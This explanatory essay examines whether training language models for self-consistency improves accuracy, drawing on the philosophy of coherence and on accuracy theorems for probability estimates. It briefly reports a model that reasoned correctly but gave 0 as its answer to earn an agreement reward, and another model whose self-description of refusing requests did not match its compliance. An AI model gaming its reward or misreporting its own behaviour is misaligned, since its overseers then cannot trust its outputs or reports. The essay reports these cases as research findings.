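# Training a Language Model to Be Consistent With Itself, and Whether That Makes It More Accurate

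## What it means to train a model on its own consistency

Consistency training is a family of methods for improving a language model without an answer key. It compares the model's outputs with one another and rewards the model when they agree, whereas ordinary training compares them with gold labels, which are correct answers from an outside source. Gold labels are expensive to produce and, as Ding notes in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), become harder to obtain as models approach expert ability. A model's own answers are cheap and unlimited, but they can agree with one another and still be wrong.

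### How a model answers, and what training changes

A language model is a neural network that computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. The draw is random, so the same question can get different answers. A model asked a hundred times for the capital of Australia might answer Canberra seventy times and Sydney thirty times.

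That 70% is how often the model produces an answer, not the chance that the answer is right. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* about measures computed from token probabilities, because a completion can be highly probable under the model and still be false. A user can also ask the model to state a probability in words or figures, which may differ from the frequency.

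Researchers often call these outputs the model's beliefs. A model's belief, in this sense, is just the answer or probability it gives when asked whether a claim is true. *BASIL* (2025), a study of models that defer too much to their users, uses this definition and assumes nothing about hidden internal states. The usage has some empirical support. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave each model 16 different prompts about each of 500 cases in three domains, including kidney disease screening. They then tried to predict some of the responses from a single number per case, inferred from the other responses. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons, and in the best models one stated probability provided more than 90% of that predictive power. Weak models did much worse on both measures.

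Beliefs in this sense can be inaccurate or inconsistent. They are accurate when they agree with the true answers, and consistent when outputs on related questions do not conflict under a stated rule, such as "two different answers cannot both be right". Inconsistency is common enough to be worth training away. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that probabilities elicited in separate conversations frequently break basic rules of probability, although stronger models are mostly coherent within a single dialogue.

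After pretraining on a large body of text, a language model is usually trained further in one of two ways. Supervised fine-tuning uses pairs of an input *x* and a target output *y*, and adjusts the model's parameters to make *y* more probable after *x*. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes several answers of its own, a reward function scores each one, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable. For a mathematics problem, the reward is typically 1 if the final answer matches the gold label and 0 otherwise. Both methods work the same way when the target or label is wrong, so they can train the model toward a wrong answer.

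Consistency training uses these same methods but takes the training signal from the model's own outputs. In fine-tuning, the target is a pseudo-label, an answer the model produced that training treats as correct. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) describes a simple way to make one. The model drafts a response, then receives the draft with an instruction to improve it, and the second version becomes the target. In reinforcement learning, the reward is based on agreement. For instance, a sampled answer earns 1 if it matches the most common answer among the samples for the same prompt.

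### Three kinds of agreement

The simplest kind is agreement between repeated answers. The model answers one question many times, or in several wordings or languages, and training rewards it for giving the same answer each time. The reasoning may differ between samples, but *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) states that a strong model should always reach the same final answer. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that the most frequent of several sampled answers is reliably more accurate than a single one, so agreement is evidence of correctness before the model is trained on it. It is less clear whether this holds after training, because training changes the samples that produce the agreement.

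Another kind of consistency holds between a model's answers and its evaluations or descriptions of them. A model may write a solution in one conversation and grade it as wrong in another, or state a policy that its behaviour does not follow. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, which described itself as declining requests that involve discrimination but complied with a request to argue that people should ignore non-western thinkers. Training can reduce this mismatch by changing either the descriptions or the behaviour. When the researchers trained the descriptions, a separate auditor model's success at predicting refusals from them rose from 36% to 92%. When they trained the behaviour, the failure rate on a benchmark of harmful requests fell from 15.0% to 0.5%. Both methods make the model more consistent,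 but the first only makes it describe its bad behaviour accurately, while the second corrects the behaviour. The researchers had to choose between them, because an agreement score does not show which is better.

The third kind of consistency is agreement between logically related claims. A model that accepts a claim should also accept whatever that claim entails, and should not accept anything that contradicts it. Because the questions differ in content, repeating a memorised answer is not enough to be consistent, and a mistake about one claim may conflict with correct answers about others.

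### One objective for all three

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper that argues for training language models on self-consistency in general, put all of these under a single formula. Take a set of related inputs *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ and let the model produce outputs *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ. A consistency function φ (phi) scores the whole set together, and training maximises its expected value:

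E[ φ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ) ]

The expectation averages over the outputs the model might produce. In the paper's main template, φ depends on a relation between inputs and a matching relation between outputs. φ is −1 if the inputs satisfy the first relation but the outputs don't satisfy the second, and 0 otherwise.

For paraphrases, the input relation is "these two questions mean the same" and the output relation is "these two answers are equivalent". Suppose a model answers Canberra 70% of the time to one wording of the Australian question and 40% of the time to another, and otherwise answers Sydney. The two answers match with probability 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46, so the expected value of φ is −0.54. Training can raise it to the maximum of 0 by making the model give the same answer to both wordings every time, whether that answer is Canberra or Sydney.

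In the paper's example of a contradiction, a model has just learned the statement "Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan" and labels it true. It should then label as false any statement that contradicts this one, such as one placing the Meiji era in Japan's feudal period. But the learned statement is itself false, because Japan has had several emperors since Meiji. φ rewards the model for labelling statements consistently with whatever it has accepted, whether or not that is true. Read literally, the rule requires contradictory statements to get opposite labels, so it penalises a model that correctly labels both of these false. A looser rule, that contradictory statements must not both be labelled true, avoids this problem.

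### Three claims, eight sets of answers

An example with three yes/no claims shows how much such rules can achieve. The claims are that whales are mammals, that whales breathe air, and that whales are fish. The first entails the second, because all mammals breathe air, and contradicts the third, because no mammal is a fish. The three answers can combine in eight ways.

| Mammals? | Breathe air? | Fish? | Rule broken | Right answers |
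|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | none | 3 |
| no | yes | no | none | 2 |
| no | yes | yes | none | 1 |
| no | no | no | none | 1 |
| no | no | yes | none | 0 |
| yes | yes | yes | contradiction | 2 |
| yes | no | no | entailment | 2 |
| yes | no | yes | both | 1 |

The rules exclude three sets of answers and leave five, of which one is true. One of the remaining sets is the old belief that whales are fish that do not breathe air, which is consistent but wrong on every claim. The excluded sets contain more right answers on average (1.67 out of 3) than the remaining sets do (1.4). Both rules apply only when the model answers "yes" to the first claim. That is the right answer, so the rules constrain the model's other answers only when it gets the first one right.

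Making an inconsistent set of answers consistent can therefore make it more or less accurate. Suppose the answers are yes, no, no. Changing the second to yes makes all three correct, while changing the first to no leaves only the third correct. If the answers are yes, no, yes, only the first is correct, and changing it is the only single change that restores consistency.

### Degenerate solutions

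Answering "no" to everything deserves special attention. It satisfies these two rules, and it would satisfy any number of further entailments and contradictions of the same form. This is a degenerate solution, a way to satisfy the consistency rule without being informative. (A further rule, that exactly one of a claim and its negation must be true, would block this particular one.)

Degenerate solutions occur in practice. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, on science questions and rewarded it only for agreement among its sampled answers. At step 846, the model still reasoned sensibly. It found the correct mass, 68.4 grams, in a problem about a sugar solution and the correct formula for the maximum speed in one about a rotating wheel, but gave 0 as its final answer to both. All the other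 samples for these problems also ended in 0, so each response earned the full reward.

Pres and colleagues acknowledge the danger, noting that models can become overly cautious and so avoid contradiction trivially. They conclude that self-consistency training "should not operate in isolation" and suggest combining it with ordinary training that rewards helpful and specific answers, or applying it as a late refinement with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. They also think a model that could consistently explain its own behaviour would be valuable even if it were somewhat less accurate.

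These safeguards are sensible against a model that answers 0 to everything, but they offer less protection against a set of beliefs that is informative but false. A penalty for drift may help to preserve such a set, since it keeps the model near where it started. In the whale example, suppose a model answers the three questions independently, and its makers sample many sets of answers, discard the inconsistent ones and fine-tune the model until it reproduces the mix that remains. If it started by answering "yes" with probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, the fully correct set grows from 34% of its output to 63%, and average accuracy rises from 70% to 79%. If it started at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, leaning towards the old belief, the set that is wrong on everything grows from 29% to 40%, and average accuracy falls from 33% to 27%.

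In both cases, the filter multiplies the share of every surviving set by the same factor, so the consistent set that had the largest share before filtering still has the largest share afterwards. Repeated training, or more connections among the claims, may change this. The result then depends largely on whether the model's errors are independent enough to contradict one another or recur together across every question that might have exposed them. A property other than truth may also fit the rule equally well. Researchers still need to establish, for each method, when training for consistency favours the true set over other consistent sets.

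## Agreeing witnesses: when coherence is evidence of truth

Philosophers faced a similar problem in human knowledge long before language models existed. People seldom check a belief directly against the world. More often they compare it with other beliefs, memories and reports, and become more confident when these support one another, which philosophers call coherence. (Probability theorists also call probabilities coherent when they obey the axioms, but that is a different property with its own theorems about accuracy.) Olsson (2002) remarks in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* that a good novel may be more coherent than reality, so coherence can't be evidence of truth in all circumstances. Philosophers debate what other conditions must hold for it to be evidence.

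### Two witnesses and ten answers

The American philosopher C. I. Lewis gave the best-known example in 1946. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* quotes his description of "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story". Each report may be weak evidence by itself. But there are many false stories a mistaken witness could tell, so two mistaken witnesses will rarely tell the same one. Lewis compared such a coincidence to drawing repeatedly from a very large number of marbles and getting the only white one every time.

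Suppose a question has ten equally likely answers. Each witness gives the right one with probability 0.3 and otherwise picks evenly among the nine wrong ones. Two independent witnesses are both right with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and they agree on a wrong answer with probability 9 × (0.7/9)², or about 0.054. If they agree, they are right with probability 0.09/(0.09 + 0.054), or about 0.62, even though each of them is usually wrong. A third independent witness who gives the same answer raises this to 0.86. With a hundred possible answers instead of ten, two witnesses who agree are right with probability of about 0.95.

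The result changes a great deal with the assumptions about the witnesses.

| Two witnesses, ten answers | Both right | Both give the same wrong answer | Right, if they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, each right 30% of the time | 0.09 | 0.054 | 0.62 |
| Same, but the second copies the first one time in ten | 0.111 | 0.119 | 0.48 |
| The second always copies the first | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
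| Independent, each right 10% of the time | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Each right 30% of the time, with one popular wrong answer | 0.09 | 0.255 | 0.26 |

A witness who always copies another adds no evidence, and even occasional copying weakens the evidence that agreement provides. Witnesses who are right one time in ten do no better than chance, so when they agree, the probability that their answer is true is still one in ten.

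In the last row, each witness gives the same popular wrong answer with probability 0.5 and spreads the remaining 0.2 evenly over the other eight. When two witnesses agree, their answer is right with probability 0.26, which is lower than for a single report, because they have probably both made the popular mistake. A third agreeing witness lowers the probability to 0.18. This happens even though the witnesses have not copied each other and each is as accurate as in the first row. A judge who knew which mistake was popular could allow for it, since agreement on any other answer would be right with probability 0.95. A judge who did not know this and assumed independence would put the probability that two agreeing witnesses are right at 0.62. Estimating witnesses' error rates from how often they agree also requires assuming independence.

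### Can coherence create credibility?

Lewis thought that coherence could only strengthen reports that already had some credibility. Laurence BonJour, another American philosopher, made a stronger claim in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985). The book addressed an old problem about justification. If every belief needs a reason, and every reason is another belief, the chain seems never to end. Foundationalists stop it at basic beliefs that need no support from others, such as reports of present experience. BonJour argued instead that justification belongs primarily to a whole system of beliefs, and that a single belief is justified by belonging to a coherent system.

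For BonJour, coherence required more than avoiding contradictions. A system is more coherent if its beliefs have many strong inferential connections, and less coherent if it divides into unrelated parts or contains facts it can't explain. BonJour also held that Lewis's own example worked even if the witnesses had no initial credibility, because if they were independent, enough agreement would leave truth-telling as the only available explanation.

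Probability theory does not support this. Let A be a claim and let E₁ and E₂ be two witnesses' reports that A is true. The reports are independent, in the sense that matters here, if one carries no further information about the other once it is settled whether A is true. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence, then gives the odds on A after both reports:

P(A | E₁, E₂) / P(¬A | E₁, E₂) = [P(A) / P(¬A)] × [P(E₁ | A) / P(E₁ | ¬A)] × [P(E₂ | A) / P(E₂ | ¬A)]

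Each of the last two factors is the probability of a report if A is true divided by its probability if A is false. For a witness who is right 30% of the time, the factor is 0.3/0.078, or about 3.9, and two such factors turn odds of 1 to 9 into odds of about 1.65 to 1. If a report has no credibility of its own, its factor is 1, so any number of such reports leaves the odds unchanged. Michael Huemer published a proof of this kind in 1997, and Olsson extended it to witnesses who report different but related claims.

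The formula also applies when one mistake is popular. Once one witness has given a wrong answer, the chance that the other gives the same one rises from 0.078 to 0.36, because the first has probably chosen the popular mistake. The chance of a second matching report when the answer is right is only 0.30, so the second factor, corrected for this dependence, is 0.30/0.36, which is below 1. Witnesses who have never met can therefore fail the independence condition if something misleads them in the same way.

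BonJour's defenders have questioned how the proof formalizes the dispute. William Roche suggested that by "no credibility" BonJour meant a report that leaves its claim with a probability of 0.5. But with ten possible answers, a witness who is right half the time is very informative, and two who agree are right with probability 0.9. Huemer later withdrew the 1997 argument and proposed other conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as P(E₂ | E₁, A) > P(E₂ | E₁, ¬A) for independence and P(A | E₁, ¬E₂) = P(A) for lack of credibility. These allow agreement to raise the probability of A, but they also give a single report some credibility. The first condition means that another report raises the probability above its value after one report, and the second means that an uncorroborated report leaves it at P(A). The probability after one report, before anyone knows whether another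 will follow, is an average of those two cases. It must be higher than P(A), so a single report already has some of the credibility that Lewis required.

Lewis was also wrong to think it enough to know that memories have some initial credibility above zero, and that sufficient coherence would supply the rest. The amount of initial credibility matters. In the ten-answer example, two agreeing witnesses have only a 0.36 probability of being right if each is right 20% of the time, against 0.62 if each is right 30% of the time. As Olsson argues, we can't say how much agreement is enough unless we can say how credible the sources are.

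### Rival systems and the need for observation

Coherence theories also face two older objections. According to the isolation objection, coherence is a relation among beliefs, so a system could be perfectly coherent and have no contact with the world. The alternative systems objection is that many incompatible systems could be equally coherent. At most one can be wholly true, and coherence can't show which.

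BonJour answered both with the Observation Requirement. Some beliefs, which he called cognitively spontaneous, arise without inference, as when a person looks at a desk and finds themselves believing that there is a red book on it. A justified system must treat a reasonable variety of these beliefs as reliable, so it keeps taking in beliefs that did not come from the rest of the system. An invented system might be coherent at first, but later observations would probably disrupt it.

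Hauptli (2013), in *Lectures on Bonjour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge Chapter 8*, sets out the argument that BonJour built on this. Constant new observations would normally force a coherent system to change. If it still stays coherent and stable for a long time, BonJour argued, the best explanation is that its beliefs match the world closely enough for new observations to cause little trouble. This is a much better reason for trusting coherence than internal agreement at a single moment, because new observations could have disrupted the system.

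A pure coherence theory may not be entitled to that test. Hauptli notes that BonJour's requirement sometimes seems to guarantee only apparent input. A false system could contain the beliefs that it receives observations and that they confirm it. BonJour had replied that a system counts only if someone really holds and applies it, but withdrew that reply in *Haack on Justification and Experience* (1997). To know which beliefs they hold, and which of them arose spontaneously, people need an awareness of their own minds that doesn't rest on coherence. BonJour concluded that no thoroughgoing coherence theory could guarantee input from the world, but still expected coherence to play a major part in the correct view.

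That leaves something close to Lewis's position, which philosophers call weak foundationalism. Observations and memories start with a little credibility, and their coherence adds to it. The next question is whether more coherence always makes them more credible.

### The detective and the twin

Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that making a set of beliefs more coherent does not make it more likely to be true. Merricks (1995) reproduces their example in *On Behalf of the Coherentist*. A detective believes that Mr. Dunnit committed a murder. Dunnit had a motive, and several credible witnesses claim to have seen the crime. But another credible witness claims to have seen Dunnit two hundred miles away at the time. Then the detective finds good evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin, whom this last witness saw. Adding the claim about the twin removes the conflict and makes the detective's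 beliefs more coherent. Yet the larger set is less likely to be entirely true, because it contains every claim in the smaller set and one more that could be false.

Merricks accepted the arithmetic but denied that a belief system should be judged by its chance of being free of error. People want true beliefs, and someone whose only aim was to avoid error should believe almost nothing. Learning about the twin makes the belief the detective cares about, that Dunnit is guilty, more likely to be true.

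In 2002, Luc Bovens and Olsson found a deeper problem with Klein and Warfield's comparison, which used the probabilities of the claims without the evidence the detective has received for each one. It should have used the probabilities given all the reports, and a larger set of claims comes with an additional report.

The Stanford entry uses a simpler case. One source reports that Tweety is a bird, another that Tweety can't fly, and a third that Tweety is a penguin. To add numbers, suppose that before any report Tweety has a 48% chance of being a flying bird, a 1% chance of being a penguin, a 1% chance of being some other flightless bird, and a 50% chance of being an animal that is neither a bird nor able to fly. Each source works independently and is ten times as likely to make its report if the report is true as if it is false.

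Before the reports, the probability that the first two claims are both true is 2%, and the probability that all three are true is 1%. This drop is Klein and Warfield's point. Given the first two reports, the probability that the first two claims are both true is 17%. Given all three reports, the probability that all three claims are true is 48%. The third claim made the story more specific, but it also explained how a bird could be unable to fly, and it came with evidence of its own.

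### Putting a number on coherence

A general link between coherence and truth requires a way to say which of two sets is more coherent. Philosophers have proposed many coherence measures, which are formulas that give a set of claims a score based only on the probabilities of the claims and their combinations. They take no account of who reported the claims or how reliable the reporters are. Two of the simplest are:

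Overlap: P(A and B) / P(A or B)

Shogenji's measure: P(A and B) / [P(A) × P(B)]

Overlap is the number of cases that both claims cover divided by the number that at least one covers, so it can't exceed 1. The philosopher Tomoji Shogenji's 1999 measure divides the chance that both claims are true by what that chance would be if the claims were unrelated. Suppose a robbery has ten equally likely suspects. If two witnesses both name Steve, overlap is 1 and Shogenji's measure is 10. If both say only that it was Steve, Martin or David, overlap is still 1, but Shogenji's measure falls to 3.3, because agreeing on three names out of ten is less striking than agreeing on one. If one says "Steve, Martin or David" and the other says "Steve, John or James", overlap is 0.2 and Shogenji's measure is 1.1.

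A coherence measure is truth-conducive if a higher score always means a higher probability that the whole set is true, given the reports. Nobody expects this to hold without restrictions, because a slightly incoherent set of reports from excellent witnesses may deserve more trust than a perfectly coherent set from poor ones. The claim therefore applies only when other things are equal, meaning that the witnesses in both cases are independent, somewhat credible and equally reliable. The impossibility results show that no measure is truth-conducive even under these restrictions.

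### Why every measure fails

Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published the first of these proofs in 2003. *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings* (Bovens and Hartmann 2006) gives a short version with numbers. It compares two sets of three claims, called S and T here, by how likely it is that none, one, two or all three of the claims are false before any reports come in.

| Number of false claims | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
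|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set S | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Set T | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

Three independent, equally reliable witnesses report the three claims in a set. Write a₀ to a₃ for the four numbers in its row, and *x* for the probability of a report if its claim is false divided by its probability if the claim is true. A value near 0 means a very reliable witness, and a value of 1 a worthless one. The probability that all three claims are true, given the reports, is

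a₀ / (a₀ + a₁*x* + a₂*x*² + a₃*x*³)

With good witnesses (*x* = 0.1), this is 0.61 for S and 0.65 for T. With poorer ones (*x* = 0.5), it is 0.17 for S and 0.15 for T. The order reverses at *x* = 0.2.

This happens because each false claim requires another mistaken report. Good witnesses seldom make even one mistake, so the main risk is that exactly one claim is false, which is more likely in S. Poor witnesses could easily make two mistakes, and T has a 70% prior chance of exactly two false claims.

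A coherence measure depends only on the probabilities of the claims, so it must rank S and T the same way however reliable the witnesses are. But T is more likely to be true when the witnesses are good, and S is more likely when they are poor, so ranking either set higher has a counterexample. A tie also fails, because Bovens and Hartmann require a set at least as coherent as another to be at least as likely to be true. Both sets have the same prior probability of being wholly true, 0.05, so a difference in priors can't explain the result.

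Olsson's *The Impossibility of Coherence* (2005) gives an alternative proof that is logically unrelated to the first. It needs only two witnesses who make the same report, but it treats their reliability as uncertain. For example, suppose two witnesses name the same suspect, and each has some chance of being a truth-teller and otherwise names a suspect at random. If that chance is 10%, they are right with probability 0.33 when there are ten suspects and 0.60 when there are two. But if it is 60%, they are right with probability 0.97 when there are ten suspects and 0.94 when there are two.

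Witnesses who agree on one of ten suspects are more surprising than witnesses who agree on one of two, but each of the ten was less likely to be guilty in the first place. Which effect is larger depends on how common truth-tellers are among the witnesses. Shogenji's measure scores the ten-suspect case higher, so it fails when truth-tellers are rare, and a measure that scored the two-suspect case higher would fail when they are common. Olsson's theorem shows more generally that any measure that gives different scores to different cases of full agreement has a counterexample.

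That theorem doesn't apply to overlap, because overlap always gives full agreement a score of 1, but overlap can be lower when the evidence is stronger. In an example from Olsson's 2002 paper, two people report that a die landed on one. In another case, 99 people report this and one more reports that it landed on one or two. Overlap is lower in the second case, although a hundred witnesses who nearly all agree are obviously better evidence than two.

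### What is left of the link

These theorems are compatible with Lewis's example. Agreement between independent, credible witnesses still raises the probability of what they agree on. The theorems rule out a single scale of coherence on which a higher position always means a better chance of truth. To judge which of two coherent stories is more likely to be true, we also need information about their sources.

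*On the alleged impossibility of coherence* (Meijs and Douven, 2007) describes several ways coherence theorists might resist Bovens and Hartmann's result. The most promising is to dispute what "other things equal" should cover, since a longer list of things held equal leaves fewer possible counterexamples. *On the alleged impossibility of Bayesian Coherentism* (Schupbach, 2007) argues that different measures of coherence call for different lists, and that some plausible ones avoid the result.

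This can go too far, as when Shogenji proposed comparing only sets whose claims have the same product of individual probabilities. That product is the denominator of Shogenji's own coherence measure. When it is fixed, a set scores higher exactly when the prior probability that all its claims are true is higher. The link between coherence and probability then holds by definition and gives no independent reason to trust coherence.

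Bovens and Hartmann prefer to give up the assumption that any two sets can be ranked by coherence. A list of symptoms that all point to one disease is clearly more coherent than a list of symptoms that rarely occur together. But for sets like S and T, there may be no fact about which is more coherent. This is a reasonable solution, though it means that coherence gives no guidance exactly when the comparison is hard.

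Coherence may also be better evidence about the witnesses than about what they report. In the example with ten suspects, agreement raises the chance that a given witness is a truth-teller from 10% to 17%. With two suspects, the chance rises only to 11%, so the more striking agreement is the better sign of reliability. Olsson and Stefan Schubert proved in 2007 that, in a simple standard case, greater coherence on some measures, including Shogenji's, is a better sign of reliability. But in 2012 Schubert showed that this holds for no measure in general, so the problem arises for reliability as well as for truth.

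Coherence is still linked to truth in weaker ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which, for almost all the established measures of coherence, the more coherent set was also more probable in most cases. Incoherence is also often a good reason to reconsider one's beliefs, even when it does not show which ones to give up.

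## Incoherent probability estimates and what repairing them guarantees

Probability theorists call a set of probabilities coherent if a single distribution over the possible outcomes could produce every number in it. Giving rain tomorrow a probability of 0.7 and no rain a probability of 0.5 is incoherent, because the two must add up to 1. The impossibility theorems do not apply to this kind of coherence. Mathematicians have proved that for any incoherent set of probabilities, there is a particular change that would make the set more accurate overall, whatever turns out to be true.

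### Scoring a probability

A probability of 0.7 is neither right nor wrong, so measuring its accuracy requires a scoring rule. The usual one is the Brier score, which dates from 1950. It is the squared difference between the probability *p* and the outcome *y*, where *y* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false:

Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

Lower scores are better. A probability of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the claim is true and 0.49 if it is false, while 0.5 scores 0.25 either way. For several claims, researchers add or average the scores.

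A scoring rule is proper if announcing your real probability estimate always gives you the best expected score. One proper rule squares the difference between the announced probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a person whose real estimate is 0.6. If they announce 0.6, they expect a score of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If they announce 0.65, they expect 0.2425, which is worse. Without the squares, announcing 0.65 would improve their expected score from 0.48 to 0.47.

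An average Brier score can still mislead. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a set of 50 questions that are as uncertain as a coin flip and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts all the rare events perfectly but scores 0.25 on the coin-flip questions, no better than chance, averages about 0.125. Another who knows only that the rare events have a 5% chance, but scores 0.15 on the coin-flip questions, averages about 0.1 and appears to be the better forecaster.

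### The accuracy theorem

The oldest argument for coherent probabilities is that incoherent ones can lead someone to accept bets that are certain to lose money. Suppose someone gives rain a probability of 70% and no rain a probability of 50%, and so will pay $0.70 for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and $0.50 for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. The two tickets cost $1.20 and together pay exactly $1, so the buyer loses $0.20 whether or not it rains. A set of bets that loses money in every outcome is called a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is open to a Dutch book exactly when it is incoherent.

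The philosopher James Joyce, in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998), considered this too practical to show what is wrong with incoherent beliefs as beliefs, and gave an argument from accuracy instead. De Finetti had already studied the question for the Brier score. Predd and colleagues then proved a version for every continuous proper scoring rule. It has two parts:

- If a set of probabilities is incoherent, some coherent set has a better total score in every possible outcome.
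- If a set of probabilities is coherent, no other set scores at least as well in every possible outcome.

For example, probabilities of 0.7 for a claim A and 0.5 for not-A add up to 1.2. Subtracting 0.1 from each gives 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to 1. The table compares this repair with some other coherent pairs.

| Probabilities of A and not-A | Total squared error if A is true | Total squared error if A is false |
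|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 (incoherent) | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.62 |

The pair 0.6 and 0.4 has a total squared error 0.02 lower than the incoherent pair's in both columns. A graph with the probability of A on the horizontal axis and the probability of not-A on the vertical axis shows why. The truth must be one of two points, (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the coherent pairs form the straight line between them. A pair's total squared error is its squared distance from the point that turns out to be true.

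The incoherent pair (0.7, 0.5) lies off the line, and the nearest point on the line, called its projection, is (0.6, 0.4). The path between them meets the line at a right angle, so by Pythagoras' theorem the old squared distance to either possible truth equals the new squared distance plus the square of the distance moved. Moving to the projection therefore reduces the squared distance by 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

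With more claims, there is one point for each combination of truth values that logic allows, and the coherent sets fill the solid shape between these points. The angle at the projection can then be wider than a right angle, which only increases the gain. In general,

error before repair ≥ (distance moved)² + error after repair

*On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets* (2020) extends this kind of inequality to infinitely many claims. Other proper scoring rules measure distance differently, so the best repair can differ slightly. Under the logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, 0.7 and 0.5 become about 0.604 and 0.396.

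The guaranteed gain grows with the size of the incoherence. If the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1 + *s*, the total gain across the two claims is *s*²/2. An excess of 0.2 gives a gain of 0.02, and an excess of 0.1 gives a gain of 0.005.

### What the theorem leaves open

Coherent probabilities can be much less accurate than incoherent ones. If A is false, the coherent pair 0.9 and 0.1 has an error of 1.62, more than twice that of the incoherent pair 0.7 and 0.5. The only coherent pairs that beat 0.7 and 0.5 whether or not A is true give A a probability between about 0.588 and 0.608. Keeping 0.7 for A and lowering not-A to 0.3 is also a natural repair, but it reduces the error if A is true and increases it if A is false. A training method that only requires the probabilities to add up to 1 could produce any of these coherent pairs.

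The theorem also doesn't guarantee that each individual answer improves. If A is true, the nearest repair raises the error on A from 0.09 to 0.16, and the total error falls only because the error on not-A drops from 0.25 to 0.16. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that puts the chance of a candidate winning an election by at least 1% of the vote at 40%, and by at least 5% at 50%. These estimates are inconsistent, because any win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. The nearest repair makes both 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both answers improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first answer was exactly right and the repair makes it worse, even though the total squared distance from the true chances falls from 0.04 to 0.025.

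The guarantee also depends on moving each probability part of the way, which isn't possible when repairing plain true/false answers. It doesn't ensure any improvement when a shared error has already made the probabilities coherent. For example, a model might wrongly give A a probability of 0.9 and reason from the same mistake that not-A has a probability of 0.1.

### Repairing human forecasts

*Aggregating disparate estimates of chance* (Osherson and Vardi, 2006) combines the judgments of a panel of experts using the coherent approximation principle. This method pools all the experts' probabilities and finds the coherent set with the smallest total squared difference from them, which is the projection from the accuracy theorem.

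Simple averaging would be easier, but it can leave the panel's estimates incoherent. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues illustrate this with three invented judges in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*.

| | First event | Second event | Both events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Bob | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Chris | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
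| Nearest coherent set | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Chris thinks that both events will probably happen together but that the second one probably won't happen. Chris's estimates make the judges' average incoherent too, because the average gives both events together a higher probability than the second event alone. Averages can also be incoherent when every judge is coherent but each answers only some of the questions.

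Computing an exact repair is infeasible for large panels, and Osherson and Vardi's approximate method took many hours. The faster algorithm in *Scalable Algorithms* repairs one small group of related claims at a time and repeats until the groups are consistent with each other. No step can increase the total squared error, because the truth satisfies the rules for every group. This guarantee holds even if the list of rules is incomplete, as long as the listed rules are correct.

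Osherson and Vardi found that repair improved the accuracy of panel members' forecasts on several real-world data sets. The improvement in total squared error was guaranteed in advance. It was less certain whether incoherence could also be used to decide which judges to trust. In the invented panel, Alice and Bob's averages without Chris are 0.675, 0.15 and 0.10, which are coherent, so an analyst might reasonably give Chris less weight instead of compromising between the judges.

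*Aggregating disparate judgments using a coherence penalty* (2009) turns this into a rule that gives more coherent judges larger weights. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* uses data from two studies to describe an approach in which forecasters answer extra questions related to the event of interest. The approach uses these answers to repair each forecaster's probabilities and to decide how much weight that forecaster gets.

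The largest test used nearly half a million probability estimates from about 16,000 judges about the 2008 US presidential election. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* reports that weighting judges by two measures of their likely credibility made the combined forecasts significantly more accurate than unweighted repair did.

The theorem can't explain the gains from giving more weight to the estimates of more coherent people. Those gains depend on incoherent people also being less accurate, which is often plausible, since carelessness causes both. But a person who answers 50% to every question and to its negation is perfectly coherent on those pairs, and would get a large weight without knowing anything.

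### Checking language-model forecasters

Forecasts about 2028 can't have a Brier score until 2028, but anyone can check their coherence now. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues developed ten such checks in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). The model answers each question separately. One check requires its probabilities for an event and its negation to add up to 1. Another requires the probability of P, multiplied by the probability of Q if P happens, to equal the probability of both.

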